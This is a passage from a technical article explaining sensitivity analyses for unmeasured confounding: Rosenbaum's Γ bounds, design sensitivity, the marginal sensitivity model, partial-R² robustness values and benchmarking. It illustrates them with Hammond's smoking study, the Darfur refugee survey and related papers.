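If smoking has no effect on lung cancer, the person who died would have died anyway, and hidden bias can only affect which of the two was the smoker. The test uses only the 122 *discordant* pairs, in which exactly one person died. In the other 36,853 pairs, both died or neither did, so it makes no difference which one smoked. The analyst counts the discordant pairs in which the smoker died. If chance alone decided who smoked, this count would follow a binomial distribution with 122 trials and probability one half. It would average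 61, and the probability of 110 or more (the p-value) would be about $3\times10^{-21}$.

Now allow a hidden bias of at most Γ. A count of 110 is most likely if the bias works in the same direction in every pair, so that the person who was going to die of lung cancer is always the likelier smoker, with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$. No other arrangement permitted by Γ gives a larger p-value. The worst-case p-value is therefore a binomial tail:

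$$p_{\max}(\Gamma)=\sum_{k=110}^{122}\binom{122}{k}\left(\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\right)^{122-k}.$$

| Γ | Worst-case chance that the smoker is the one who died | Expected count (observed: 110) | Largest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 61.0 | $3\times10^{-21}$ |
| 2 | 0.667 | 81.3 | $1.3\times10^{-9}$ |
| 3 | 0.750 | 91.5 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 97.6 | 0.002 |
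| 5 | 0.833 | 101.7 | 0.023 |
| 5.5 | 0.846 | 103.2 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 104.6 | 0.097 |

The bound reaches 0.05, the usual threshold for a p-value, at a Γ of about 5.47. (Hasegawa and Small repeat a figure of about 6 from Rosenbaum's textbook, but at 6 the exact bound is 0.097.) So a hidden cause that accounts for Hammond's result would have to make one member of a pair about five and a half times as likely as the other to be the smoker. It would also have to predict almost perfectly which of the two gets lung cancer, since the worst case assumes that in all 122 pairs the person who gets lung cancer was the one more likely to smoke.

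Past the crossing point, the data no longer rule out that smoking is harmless, though they don't show that it is. At Γ = 6 the possible p-values range from practically zero to 0.097, and the true one depends on a bias that nobody has measured.

Hidden biases can be much larger than 5.47. Rosenbaum (2006), in *Differential effects and generic biases in observational studies*, warns that extremely large ones have affected some studies, and includes an example from data on newborn babies in Washington. Among the mothers of 39 babies who regularly used crack cocaine during pregnancy, 92% also smoked cigarettes, compared with 22% among the mothers of 931 babies who regularly used neither crack nor marijuana. The odds of using crack were therefore about forty times as high among smokers as among non-smokers. If a researcher had studied crack and birth weight without recording cigarettes, and no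 other recorded variable had made up for the omission, Γ would have been around 40. This figure is rough because the group of crack users is small, but it is far above 5.47.

### Γ as two links

Γ describes only the link between the hidden cause and the treatment, and the bounds allow for the strongest possible link to the outcome. That makes Γ hard to compare with a particular suspected cause, such as a gene that might affect smoking strongly but lung cancer only moderately. Rosenbaum and Silber showed in 2009 how to split Γ into two parameters, one for each link.

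Suppose that one person in a pair has a hidden trait and the other lacks it. The trait makes its carrier the likelier one to get the treatment, with odds of $a$ to 1, and the likelier one to have the bad outcome, with odds of $b$ to 1. If the treatment does nothing, these two tendencies operate independently. The treatment and the outcome fall on the same person if the carrier gets both or if the other person gets both, which has probability

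$$\frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{b}{1+b}+\frac{1}{1+a}\cdot\frac{1}{1+b}=\frac{ab+1}{(1+a)(1+b)}.$$

They fall on different people with probability $(a+b)/\big((1+a)(1+b)\big)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the treated person is the one with the bad outcome, and these odds are Γ:

$$\Gamma=\frac{ab+1}{a+b}.$$

With $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 5 this is 16/8, so Γ = 2 describes a trait that triples the odds of treatment and multiplies the odds of the outcome by five. Swapping the two numbers gives the same Γ. A trait that doubles both odds gives a Γ of only 1.25. As $b$ grows without limit, Γ approaches $a$, which is the original case of a near-perfect predictor of the outcome.

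Hammond's critical value of 5.47 corresponds to a trait that multiplies the odds of both smoking and lung cancer by nearly 11. It also corresponds to a trait that multiplies the odds of smoking by 7 and the odds of lung cancer by about 24, or the odds of smoking by 20 and the odds of lung cancer by about 7.5. Converting the single bound into two numbers doesn't change the p-values, but an expert on the genetics of smoking can judge the two numbers more easily. They are odds ratios within matched pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the risk ratios behind an E-value.

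### The limit that no sample size overcomes

Hammond's critical Γ of 5.47 depends on both the 110-to-12 split and the number of pairs. If the proportions stayed the same, it would be about 7.8 with ten times as many pairs (1,100 to 120) and about 8.7 with a hundred times as many. It could not exceed 110/12, or about 9.17, because a hidden bias of that size would produce the observed split on average even if smoking had no effect.

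Rosenbaum calls this ceiling the *design sensitivity*. He defines it for a favourable situation in which the treatment works and there is no hidden bias, although the analyst cannot know this. The *power* of a sensitivity analysis at a given Γ is the probability, in this situation, that its worst-case p-value falls below 0.05. As the number of pairs grows, the power tends to 1 for every Γ below the design sensitivity and to 0 for every Γ above it.

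A randomized experiment has no such ceiling, since with enough patients it can detect any effect, however small. Rosenbaum argues that large observational studies are in one sense more vulnerable than small ones, because when little random error is left, a tiny bias can make a naive significance test come out wrong.

The ceiling depends on the statistical test as well as on the treatment. Rosenbaum works out an example in which the outcome is a measurement, the differences within pairs are normally distributed, and the treatment shifts them by half a standard deviation. He compares three tests:

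| Test | How it uses the pairs | Design sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | Ranks all pairs by the size of the difference and adds the ranks of those favouring the treatment | 3.17 |
| Brown | Ignores the third with the smallest differences and counts the largest third double | 3.60 |
| Noether | Counts only the third with the largest differences | 4.97 |

The best test for an experiment can be a poor one for an observational study. With enough pairs from the same imaginary population, an analyst who sets Γ = 4 is practically certain to call the effect fragile with Wilcoxon's test and solid with Noether's. This is because even a slight hidden bias can produce small differences, but large differences that consistently favour the treatment are harder for bias to produce. In a randomized experiment with normal data, however, Noether's test has a relative efficiency of only 0.78, so it needs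 about 28% more pairs than Wilcoxon's to reach the same power.

Trying several tests and reporting only the most favorable result raises the chance of a false positive. Rosenbaum avoids this by running Brown's and Noether's tests together, with stricter thresholds that account for using both. The combination has the larger of the two tests' design sensitivities. With 100 pairs and Γ = 2 in the same example, its power is 0.68, compared with 0.54 for Wilcoxon's test.

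For treatments that come in doses, Heng, Chiu and Kang (2024), in *Towards Robust Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types*, let the allowed bias grow with the difference in dose within a pair. If a difference of ten cigarettes a day has a Γ of 2, a difference of twenty has a Γ of 4 and thirty a Γ of 8. Earlier researchers had often cut the dose into "high" and "low", applied one Γ to every pair and concluded that pairing people with very different doses almost always makes a study more robust. Heng and colleagues point out that people whose doses differ a lot may also differ a lot in hidden ways, so such pairing helps only if the stronger contrast in dose outweighs the extra bias.

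### The marginal sensitivity model

Rosenbaum's bounds suit matched pairs and a test of "no effect". Many researchers don't match. They want an estimate of the average effect, and they obtain it by weighting people according to how likely they were to get the treatment. For this kind of study Zhiqiang Tan proposed a close relative of Γ in 2006, now known as the *marginal sensitivity model*. Write $e(x)$ for the probability of treatment among people with records $x$, which the analyst can estimate, and $e(x,u)$ for the true probability once the hidden characteristics $u$ are also known. The model assumes that

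$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

for everyone. Γ compares one person with another, whereas Λ (lambda) compares a person with the average of those who have the same records.

In the invented drug study, half of the patients took the drug, so without further records $e(x)$ is one half. By Bayes' rule, the model implies that any kind of patient is at most Λ times as common among the takers as among the non-takers, and at least $1/\Lambda$ times. "Kind" can include how the patient would fare with the drug and without it. Take Λ = 2:

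- Had the non-takers taken the drug, between 12.5% and 50% of them would have gone into hospital (half and double the takers' 25%). If everybody took it, the rate would be between 18.75% and 37.5%.
- Had the takers gone without it, between 5% and 20% of them would have gone into hospital (half and double the non-takers' 10%). If nobody took it, the rate would be between 7.5% and 15%.

The drug therefore raises the hospitalization rate by between 3.75 and 30 percentage points, compared with an unadjusted estimate of 15. Allowing for chance would widen this interval. At Λ = 2.5 the lower end reaches zero. This critical value equals the observed risk ratio, as in Cornfield's inequality, because neither method limits how strongly the hidden cause affects the outcome.

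Frailty in that study is well past the critical strength. Among frail patients, 800 took the drug and 200 did not, so their odds of taking it were 4. The odds for all patients were 1, so Λ is 4. The odds for patients who were not frail were 1/4, so a frail patient's odds were sixteen times as high and Γ is 16. In general, Γ can be anywhere from Λ to Λ², so standards learned from Γ are a poor guide to a Λ of 4.

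### One certain pair

Both Γ and Λ have to cover the most biased person in the study, which is a problem when someone's treatment was certain in advance. Hasegawa and Small show this with Robert Tibshirani and Donald Redelmeier's study of 699 drivers around Toronto in the mid-1990s who owned a cellphone and had been in a collision. The study compared each driver's phone records for the ten minutes before the crash with those for the same ten minutes on an earlier day. When the earlier day was exactly a week before, 164 drivers had been on the phone only before the crash and 21 only in the earlier period, and Hasegawa and Small compute a critical Γ of 5.53. When the earlier day was the busiest phone day of the previous three, they get 2.40.

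A driver may have been at home at that hour a week earlier and always used the landline there. If this driver was on the cellphone in only one of the two periods, it must have been the one before the crash. The probability is 1 and the odds are infinite, so the true Γ for the study is also infinite and exceeds any critical Γ, however strong the association. A reader who applied the method strictly would have to call the result fragile because of this one driver, even if hidden bias were negligible for all the others.

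Hammond's study is open to the same complaint if peer pressure made even one person in the 122 discordant pairs certain to smoke. Λ becomes infinite for any kind of patient whose doctors always prescribe the drug. Ding and VanderWeele's $a$, behind the E-value, becomes infinite if some level of the confounder occurs only among the exposed. (Bias formulas based on averages, such as those that use partial R², avoid the problem.)

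For a yes-or-no outcome, Hasegawa and Small prove that the analyst can read the critical Γ as a limit on the average bias. Let $p_s$ be the probability, in discordant pair $s$, that the person with the bad outcome is the treated one, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all pairs. Then

$$\Gamma'=\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

can take the place of Γ, and the worst-case p-value remains valid as long as the observed count is at least as large as the expected one. The reason is that a certain pair adds nothing to the random variation in the count. A mixture of certain pairs and nearly even ones therefore varies less than the same number of pairs all at the average, which makes an extreme count less likely.

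By this theorem, Hammond's p-value would still be below 0.05 if the person who died had been certain to be the smoker in 65 of his 122 discordant pairs and Γ had been 2 in the rest. The theorem doesn't extend to tests like Wilcoxon's, which give some pairs more weight than others, because the bias could be concentrated in the pairs with the most weight.

An average is also easier to estimate. In a survey of 100 people who had reported crashes, 65% had been driving at the same time on the previous day. Hasegawa and Small assign a probability of 1 to the 35% who had not and 0.5 to the rest, so $\bar p$ = 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 and Γ′ is about 2.1. The critical values for all of the comparison days are higher, so the fact that some people were not driving in the comparison period cannot explain the whole association. Allowing for an average bias of 2.1, they attribute at least 31 collisions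 to phone use when the comparison day is a week earlier, but only 5 or more when it is the busiest phone day. The critical value for the busiest phone day is 2.40, only slightly above 2.1, and the 2.1 covers just one source of bias.

Rosenbaum's original 1987 paper allows a simpler correction if an analyst is willing to say how many pairs might have had a certain treatment assignment. The analyst deletes that many pairs from those that favour the conclusion and analyses the rest as usual. Deleting 5 of the 110 favourable pairs in Hammond's study lowers the critical Γ from 5.47 to about 5.2.

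For the insulin software, whether an average is the right thing to limit depends on the claim being made. A patient with a failing memory might inject nearly every dose twice. If the claim is about how many severe lows there will be among all users, a few such patients matter only in proportion to their number, and an average is appropriate. But the developers proved a limit on the *largest* probability that their world model allows. If the model is supposed to cover every kind of patient, that limit must hold for each of them, including the forgetful one, and a low average does not ensure that it does.

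### Between the average and the worst case

Rosenbaum bounds are pessimistic partly because they apply one Γ to everybody. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (Heng and Small, 2020) considers an unmeasured factor whose effect on treatment varies with a measured covariate, such as a gene that affects people differently in different environments. A single Γ must be large enough for the environment where the gene matters most, so it overstates the possible bias everywhere else. If Γ is 4 in that environment and the gene's effect on the log-odds of treatment is half as large in another, the bound for pairs there is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. To use the sharper bound, the analyst has to supply a second sensitivity parameter for how much the gene's effect varies.

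*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (Wu and Li, 2023) allows unlimited bias in some matched sets and limits it only in the rest. Unlike the result for averages, the method works for any kind of outcome and for tests that weight sets differently. Wu and Li use it to test whether smoking raises blood levels of cadmium, a toxic metal, in an American health survey with 512 matched sets, each made up of one smoker and two similar non-smokers. Rosenbaum's usual method gives a very large critical Γ of 82.44, but the assumption that bias stays within that limit in every set fails if even one of the 512 smokers was certain to smoke.

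The new method gives a whole series of critical strengths. If smoking has no effect on cadmium, then hidden bias must have exceeded:

- 82.44 in at least one set
- 72.52 in at least 10% of the sets
- 46.90 in at least 30%
- 26.88 in at least 50%
- 11.66 in at least 70%

Wu and Li prove that all of these statements hold simultaneously at the 95% confidence level, with no correction needed for making several at once. A critic who blames hidden confounding therefore has to accept the whole list, and one smoker under irresistible peer pressure would explain only the first line. But judging the result requires an opinion about how hidden bias is spread over the 512 sets, which is more to ask of an expert than an opinion about the worst set alone.

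## Partial R², the robustness value and comparison with measured variables

Economists and political scientists usually estimate effects with linear regression, which fits the outcome as a weighted sum of the treatment and the other recorded variables. The outcome may be an income or an attitude score, for which a risk ratio makes little sense, and the data often contain no matched pairs. Textbooks have long given a formula for the error from leaving a variable out of a regression. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) rewrites that formula in terms of *partial R²*, the share of the variance unexplained by the other variables that is explained by adding one more. This version gives a single critical strength, the *robustness value*, and lets analysts compare a hidden variable with the ones they measured.

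### The error from a missing variable

Suppose that an analyst wants to run the regression

$$Y = \tau D + \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ the treatment, $X$ the recorded variables and $Z$ a confounder that nobody recorded. She wants to know $\tau$, the effect of the treatment. Without $Z$ she can only run the short regression of $Y$ on $D$ and $X$, which gives the treatment a different coefficient, $\tau_{\text{short}}$.

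To find the gap, subtract from each variable the part that $X$ predicts and mark the remainder with a tilde. The short coefficient is $\text{cov}(\tilde D,\tilde Y)/\text{var}(\tilde D)$. Substituting $\tilde Y = \tau\tilde D + \gamma\tilde Z + \varepsilon$ gives

$$\tau_{\text{short}} = \tau + \gamma\theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{cov}(\tilde D,\tilde Z)}{\text{var}(\tilde D)}.$$

The product $\gamma\theta$ is the *omitted-variable bias*. Here $\gamma$ is the change in the outcome per unit of the confounder, and $\theta$ is the difference in the confounder between people who have the same records but differ by one unit of treatment. In the invented drug study, frailty raises the risk of hospital admission by 25 percentage points and is 60 percentage points more common among the takers. The bias is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is the whole difference between the admission rates of 25% and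 10%. Cornfield's algebra gave the same product on the difference scale.

The formula is exact but awkward to use, because $\gamma$ and $\theta$ depend on the units of an unmeasured variable. A confounder such as "political attitudes" has no obvious unit, and rescaling it multiplies one factor by a constant and divides the other by the same constant.

### Two shares of variance

Write $R^2_D$ for the partial R² of the confounder with the treatment, after accounting for $X$, and $R^2_Y$ for its partial R² with the outcome, after accounting for $D$ and $X$. Let $s_D$ be the standard deviation of the treatment once $X$ has explained what it can, and $s_Y$ that of the outcome once $D$ and $X$ have. Apart from their signs, the two factors are then

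$$\theta = \sqrt{R^2_D}\;\frac{\text{sd}(\tilde Z)}{s_D}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{R^2_Y}\;\frac{s_Y}{\text{sd}(\tilde Z)\sqrt{1-R^2_D}}.$$

Multiplying them cancels the spread of the confounder, and its units go with it:

$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{R^2_Y\cdot\frac{R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}}\;\times\;\frac{s_Y}{s_D}.$$

The last factor comes from the data and puts the bias in the units of the estimate. The other two are sensitivity parameters. $R^2_Y$ cannot exceed 1, so even a confounder that predicts the outcome perfectly causes only a limited bias if its link to the treatment is weak. The fraction $R^2_D/(1-R^2_D)$, however, has no upper limit. When the confounder almost fully determines who gets the treatment, hardly any independent variation in the treatment remains, so a small error in the outcome becomes a large error in the effect.

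In the drug study, frailty explains 36% of the variance in who took the drug and 7.2% of the variance in hospital admission that the drug doesn't explain. The standard deviations are 0.372 for admission and 0.5 for the drug. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.072 \times 0.36/0.64} \times 0.745$, which is again 0.15.

In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the software that implements the method, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out that the ratio $s_Y/s_D$ equals the standard error of the short estimate times the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients), so readers can run the analysis on a published table without the data. They add that the formula covers several confounders at once, including ones that interact or have nonlinear effects. The analyst enters the share of variance that the confounders explain together, and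 the formula gives the largest bias that a group of that strength could cause.

### The robustness value

The short estimate has a similar form. Let $R^2_{YD}$ be the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome, and define $f^2 = R^2_{YD}/(1-R^2_{YD})$. Then $|\tau_{\text{short}}| = f\,s_Y/s_D$, and the scale factor is the same as in the bias. A confounder reduces the estimate to exactly zero when

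$$R^2_Y\cdot\frac{R^2_D}{1-R^2_D} = f^2.$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this. As with the E-value, setting the two strengths equal picks out one. With $R^2_Y = R^2_D = r$ the condition becomes $r^2 + f^2r - f^2 = 0$, and its positive root is the robustness value:

$$r = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

A confounder that explains less than the robustness value $r$ of both the treatment and the outcome cannot explain away the estimate, and one that explains more than $r$ of both can. In the drug study $r$ is 18.2%. Frailty explains 36% of the treatment but only 7.2% of the outcome, so the analyst cannot rely on the robustness value alone and has to use the full formula. If losing a fraction of the estimate would be enough to change the conclusion, she multiplies $f$ by that fraction.

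A second statistic, $R^2_{YD}$, is the $R^2_D$ a confounder would need to reduce the estimated effect to zero if it explained all the remaining variance in the outcome ($R^2_Y = 1$). In the drug study it is 3.9%.

### Injury and attitudes to peace in Darfur

Cinelli and colleagues take their running example from Darfur, where the Sudanese government organised attacks on civilians in 2003 and 2004 that killed an estimated 200,000 people. Chad Hazlett analysed a 2009 survey of refugees in camps in eastern Chad. He used the answers of 1,276 people who had been in their villages during an attack to study whether those injured or maimed by the attackers were more vengeful than the others or more willing to make peace.

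The regression controls for village, gender, age, occupation, household size and past voting. Injured people scored 0.097 higher on an index of pro-peace attitudes, with a standard error of 0.023. Reading this as an effect of injury requires assuming that injury was effectively random among people of the same gender in the same village. Hazlett argues that the aircraft dropped bombs too crude to aim at individuals, and that the Janjaweed militia had no reason to single people out, except that it targeted women. A critic could reply that bombs may have hit the centre of a village more often, that militiamen could see who was wealthy, or that people with certain political views took more risks.

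The calculation needs only the regression table. The estimate divided by its standard error is 4.18, with 783 degrees of freedom, so $f = 4.18/\sqrt{783} = 0.149$.

| Statistic | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Partial R² of injury with attitudes | 2.2% | Share of the variance in injury that a confounder must explain if it explains all of the remaining variance in attitudes |
| Robustness value | 13.9% | Share of both that brings the estimate to zero |
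| Robustness value at the 5% level | 7.6% | Share of both that brings the end of the 95% confidence interval to zero |

For the last row, the analyst subtracts the $1.963/\sqrt{782} = 0.070$ needed for statistical significance from $f$ and puts the remaining 0.079 into the same formula. By that formula, a confounder that explained 7.2% of the residual variance of both the treatment and the outcome would halve the estimate.

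Whether a robustness value of 13.9% is large depends on the setting, and the value itself can change with the level at which the analyst measures the variance. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, considers treatments that whole groups receive together, such as a county's exposure to rising seas. A hidden difference between counties cannot explain why people in the same county disagree about climate policy, but if the regression uses individual survey answers, the usual robustness value is calculated as if it could. In one study, only about a third (0.32) of the residual variance in attitudes was between counties, and dividing $f^2$ by 0.32 raises the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

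### Benchmarking against gender

In Darfur the natural variable to benchmark against is gender. It was the one known basis for targeting within a village, and it is also among the strongest predictors of attitudes. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12.5% of the leftover variance in attitudes and 0.9% of that in injury. Both figures are below 13.9%, so it could not explain away the estimate. Cinelli and colleagues also compute what stronger confounders would do, on the assumption that they pull the estimate down:

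| Hypothetical confounder | Estimate after adjusting for it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.097 |
| As strong as gender | 0.075 |
| Twice as strong | 0.053 |
| Three times as strong | 0.030 |
| Three times as strong as gender and past voting together | 0.024 |
| A tenth as strong as village | 0.020 |
| A fifth as strong as village | −0.068 |

The estimate stays positive even with a confounder three times as strong as gender, but it is no longer statistically significant. This comparison is demanding for the outcome but less so for the treatment, because gender explains so little of who was hurt that three times as much is under 3% of the variance. Living near the centre of a village might well explain that much, but it would also have to predict people's views on peace far better than gender does.

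The village rows look alarming because a confounder only a fifth as strong as village would reverse the conclusion. Cinelli and colleagues consider such a confounder unlikely. The attackers targeted some villages more heavily than others, and village accounts for most of the differences in attitudes. The regression already controls for village, so another confounder would need comparable strength *within* villages. That argument seems good, but it depends entirely on knowledge of the war.

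### Why the measured variable's own R² is too low

It's tempting to benchmark by reading the partial R² values of gender off the regression and assigning them to the hidden confounder. This can badly understate the bias, as a small simulation in the tutorial shows. A recorded variable $X$ and a hidden variable $Z$ are independent and exactly equally strong, and the treatment has no effect at all:

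$$D = X + Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + Z + \text{noise},$$

with all the components having variance 1. The regression of $Y$ on $D$ and $X$ gives the treatment a coefficient of 0.5, which is entirely bias. The analyst correctly believes that $Z$ is just like $X$. She finds that $X$ explains a third of the variance in $D$ and a tenth of the leftover variance in $Y$. Plugging those values into the bias formula lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.31, and she concludes that a confounder like $X$ could not explain her result.

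Both plugged-in values are too low, for different reasons:

- The treatment has a variance of 3, and $X$ accounts for 1 of it. Once $X$ is in the regression only 2 remain, and $Z$ accounts for 1 of those. So $Z$ explains half of what is left, where $X$ explained a third of the total.
- For the outcome, the distortion comes from holding the treatment fixed while leaving out $Z$. Among people with the same $D$, a high $X$ tends to go with a low $Z$, because the two add up to much the same total. The missing $Z$ therefore offsets part of the influence of $X$, whose coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5. It seems to explain 10% of the leftover variance, whereas $Z$ would explain 33%.

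With the correct values of 50% and 33%, the bias is 0.5 and the estimate falls to zero, as it should.

Formal benchmarking builds in these corrections. The analyst states how many times more of the variance the hidden variable explains than the measured one, when both are judged against the *other* recorded variables. Call the multiple $k_D$ for the treatment and $k_Y$ for the outcome. If $R^2_j$ is the measured variable's partial R² with the treatment, then

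$$R^2_D = k_D\,\frac{R^2_j}{1-R^2_j}.$$

In the simulation, $k_D$ is 1 and $R^2_j$ is 1/3, which gives the correct value of 1/2. A similar but longer formula gives an upper limit for $R^2_Y$. These formulas produce the 12.5% and 0.9% figures for gender. Both formulas treat the hidden variable as unrelated to the recorded ones, or equivalently describe only the part of it that the recorded ones do not predict.

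Informal benchmarks can go wrong with other sensitivity parameters too. *When the Propensity Model Is Wrong* (Vízner, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, simulates analysts who choose a parameter value for the marginal sensitivity model by dropping recorded variables one at a time and measuring how far the estimated odds of treatment move. If the true chance of treatment follows a U-shape in one variable but the analyst's model allows only a straight line, the estimated influence of all the other variables shrinks. The benchmark is then too low, and the result looks more robust than it is. The standard diagnostics did not reveal the problem. One simulation of one kind of error is limited evidence, but it takes little work to refit with a more flexible model and see whether the benchmark rises, as the thesis suggests.

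### Machine-learned models

The formulas so far assume a linear regression, but many analysts now use machine learning to predict the outcome and the chance of treatment without assuming linearity. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the bias formula to that case. It compares a "short" analysis, which lacks the hidden variables, with the "long" one that would include them.

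Their starting point is that many causal estimates are weighted averages of predicted outcomes. For the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, the weights depend on each person's probability of treatment. Leaving out a confounder introduces an error into the predictions and an error into the weights, and the bias is the average, over the population, of the product of the two. It breaks down into four factors:

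$$|\text{bias}| = |\rho|\times C_Y\times C_D\times S.$$

$C_Y$ is the square root of the share of the outcome's leftover variance that the hidden variables explain. $C_D$ measures their strength with the treatment, and for a regression coefficient it equals $\sqrt{R^2_D/(1-R^2_D)}$. The data determine the scale $S$, which shrinks as the recorded variables explain more of the outcome. $S$ grows as they explain more of the treatment, which is why adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment can enlarge the bias.

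The new factor is $\rho$, the correlation between the errors in the predictions and the errors in the weights. Omitting a variable causes bias only if these errors are correlated. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hidden $U$ is normally distributed around zero, the treatment is $U^2$ and the outcome is $\theta U^2 + U$. Knowing $U$ would explain all of the variance in the treatment and all of the leftover variance in the outcome, yet omitting it causes no bias, because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated. An analyst who knows nothing about $\rho$ sets it to 1, which gives the largest possible bias.

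The result depends on averages over people, whereas Γ and Λ limit the single worst distortion. Suppose nearly all patients have a 50% chance of getting a drug, but for hidden reasons one in a thousand has a 99% chance and another one in a thousand has a 1% chance. Λ is 99, but the hidden reasons explain only 0.19% of the variance in treatment, which is the figure that matters for a regression coefficient.

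Averaging does not remove the problem for every kind of estimate. The formula for the drug's average effect uses the gain in *precision*, the inverse of the variance, and extreme patients have more weight in that gain. In the example, the gain corresponds to a strength of 4.6%. If a patient's treatment were completely certain, the precision would be infinite and this formula would not apply, but the formula for the regression coefficient still would.

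Analysts who are used to Λ can convert it. For a regression coefficient, a limit of Λ implies that

$$C_D^2 \le \frac{(\Lambda-1)^2}{4\Lambda}.$$

In the drug study, frailty had a Λ of 4, so the limit is 9/16. This corresponds to an $R^2_D$ of 36%, exactly the share frailty explains.

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) applies the robustness value to a problem without confounding, in which a trial's participants differ from the people who will later get the treatment. The omitted variable affects both who joins the trial and how well the treatment works. In the paper's example, age is the strongest recorded variable of this kind. The product of its two partial R² values is 0.02, which the analyst compares with the robustness value.

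### Must hidden variables resemble measured ones?

Benchmarking works only if the measured variables are a guide to the hidden ones. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and researchers record what is easy to record. In the Washington data on newborns, the odds of crack use were about forty times as high among mothers who smoked. A study that had recorded only the mothers' ages and schooling would have had no benchmark nearly that strong.

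Researchers also use measured variables less formally, by adding or dropping some of them and pointing out that the estimate barely changes. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, found explicit checks of this general kind in 52 of the 56 papers that one economics journal published in 2023. Such checks measure only the differences between analyses the researcher can run. Prallon shows how to link these checks to bias from unobserved variables, but the link needs its own assumptions.

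The case for benchmarking is strongest when researchers know how people came to be treated. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) recommends it when researchers have good reason to think particular recorded variables drive treatment. Gender in the Darfur study fits that description reasonably well, but a long list of variables that a survey happened to include does not, even if a few of them are strong.

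*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that the earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded variables are related to the omitted ones, as they usually are in practice. In the Darfur survey, for instance, an omitted variable such as wealth would be related to recorded ones such as age and occupation. The mathematics stays valid if the analysis considers only the part of wealth that the recorded variables do not predict, but an expert must then judge the strength of something harder to picture than wealth itself.

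### Oster's delta and the sign of an effect

Economists often use a different parameter, *delta* (δ), which Emily Oster proposed in 2019. It compares "selection on unobservables" with "selection on observables". The predictable part of the outcome has one component due to the recorded variables and another due to the hidden ones. Delta is how steeply the treatment rises with the hidden component, divided by how steeply it rises with the recorded one. Researchers usually report the delta at which the effect would be zero, and regard a result as robust if that value is above 1.

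Masten and Poirier's *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2023) shows that Oster's delta can mislead. The omitted-variable strength at which the data become compatible with an effect of exactly zero can differ from the strength at which they become compatible with an effect of the opposite sign, because the estimate can change sign without passing through zero. For a given delta, the effect has to solve a cubic equation, which can have more than one solution, and near δ = 1 the bias can grow without limit.

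Masten and Poirier's main example uses data from a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party. The effect is exactly zero only at a delta of −32, which looks very robust. But at a delta of 0.586, a negative solution about as large as the original positive estimate also fits the data. They prove that, unless the analyst limits how large the bias may be, the critical delta for a change of sign is never above 1, so no result would be robust to a change of sign by the usual standard. Between 2019 and 2021, 23 papers in the five leading economics journals formally reported the method's results. The *American Economic Review* published the criticism in July 2026.

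The problem comes from fixing delta at an exact value. Masten and Poirier prove that the two critical strengths agree whenever raising the parameter only widens a single interval of possible effects. Limits on partial R² work this way, because a higher limit allows every effect that a lower one did and a little more on each side, so the estimate cannot change sign without passing through zero. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the robustness value or to bounds based on Γ.

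### When parameters disagree

Sensitivity parameters can disagree about how strong a hidden variable is. Suppose ten unrelated variables are all equally related to the treatment and all equally related to the outcome. Oster's delta is 1 whether one or nine of them are hidden, because it compares slopes, and the slopes don't depend on how many variables produce them. The ratio of explained variances, which the formal benchmarks use, rises from 1/9 with one hidden to 9 with nine hidden.

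Two parameters can also rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. In the earlier illustration, 0.9% of smokers and 0.1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. If the two groups are equally large, the smoking result looks much sturdier than the drug study's by E-value (about 17.5 against 4.44) but much more fragile by robustness value (5.5% against 18.2%).

This is because lung cancer is rare in this illustration, and hardly anything explains much of the variance in a rare yes-or-no event. Smoking explains only 0.3% of the variance in lung cancer. A trait found in one person in twelve would reach 5.5% only if every case occurred among its carriers. For a rare outcome, a small robustness value can therefore describe a very strong confounder, and readers who judge 5% by the standards of studies of attitudes or incomes will misjudge it. The problem would be worse for a bound of one in a million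 on severe low blood sugar.

### Calibrated sensitivity models

Most researchers benchmark after they have finished the main analysis. They compute a critical strength, then compare it with the strength of a measured variable. In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) criticise researchers for sometimes failing to justify their choice of comparison, and for usually treating the measured variable's strength as known although it is estimated with error.

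McClean and colleagues put the comparison into the assumption itself. Let $U$ be the amount of unmeasured confounding and $M$ the amount of measured confounding, in the same terms. Instead of assuming that $U$ is below some fixed number, the analyst assumes that

$$U \le cM$$

and raises $c$ until the conclusion fails. (McClean and colleagues write Γ for the multiple $c$, but it is not Rosenbaum's Γ.) The critical value then answers the question that people generally have in mind: how many times stronger than the measured confounding would the hidden confounding have to be? The confidence interval also reflects the uncertainty in $M$. Allowing for it can make a result either more or less robust than the usual comparison suggests.

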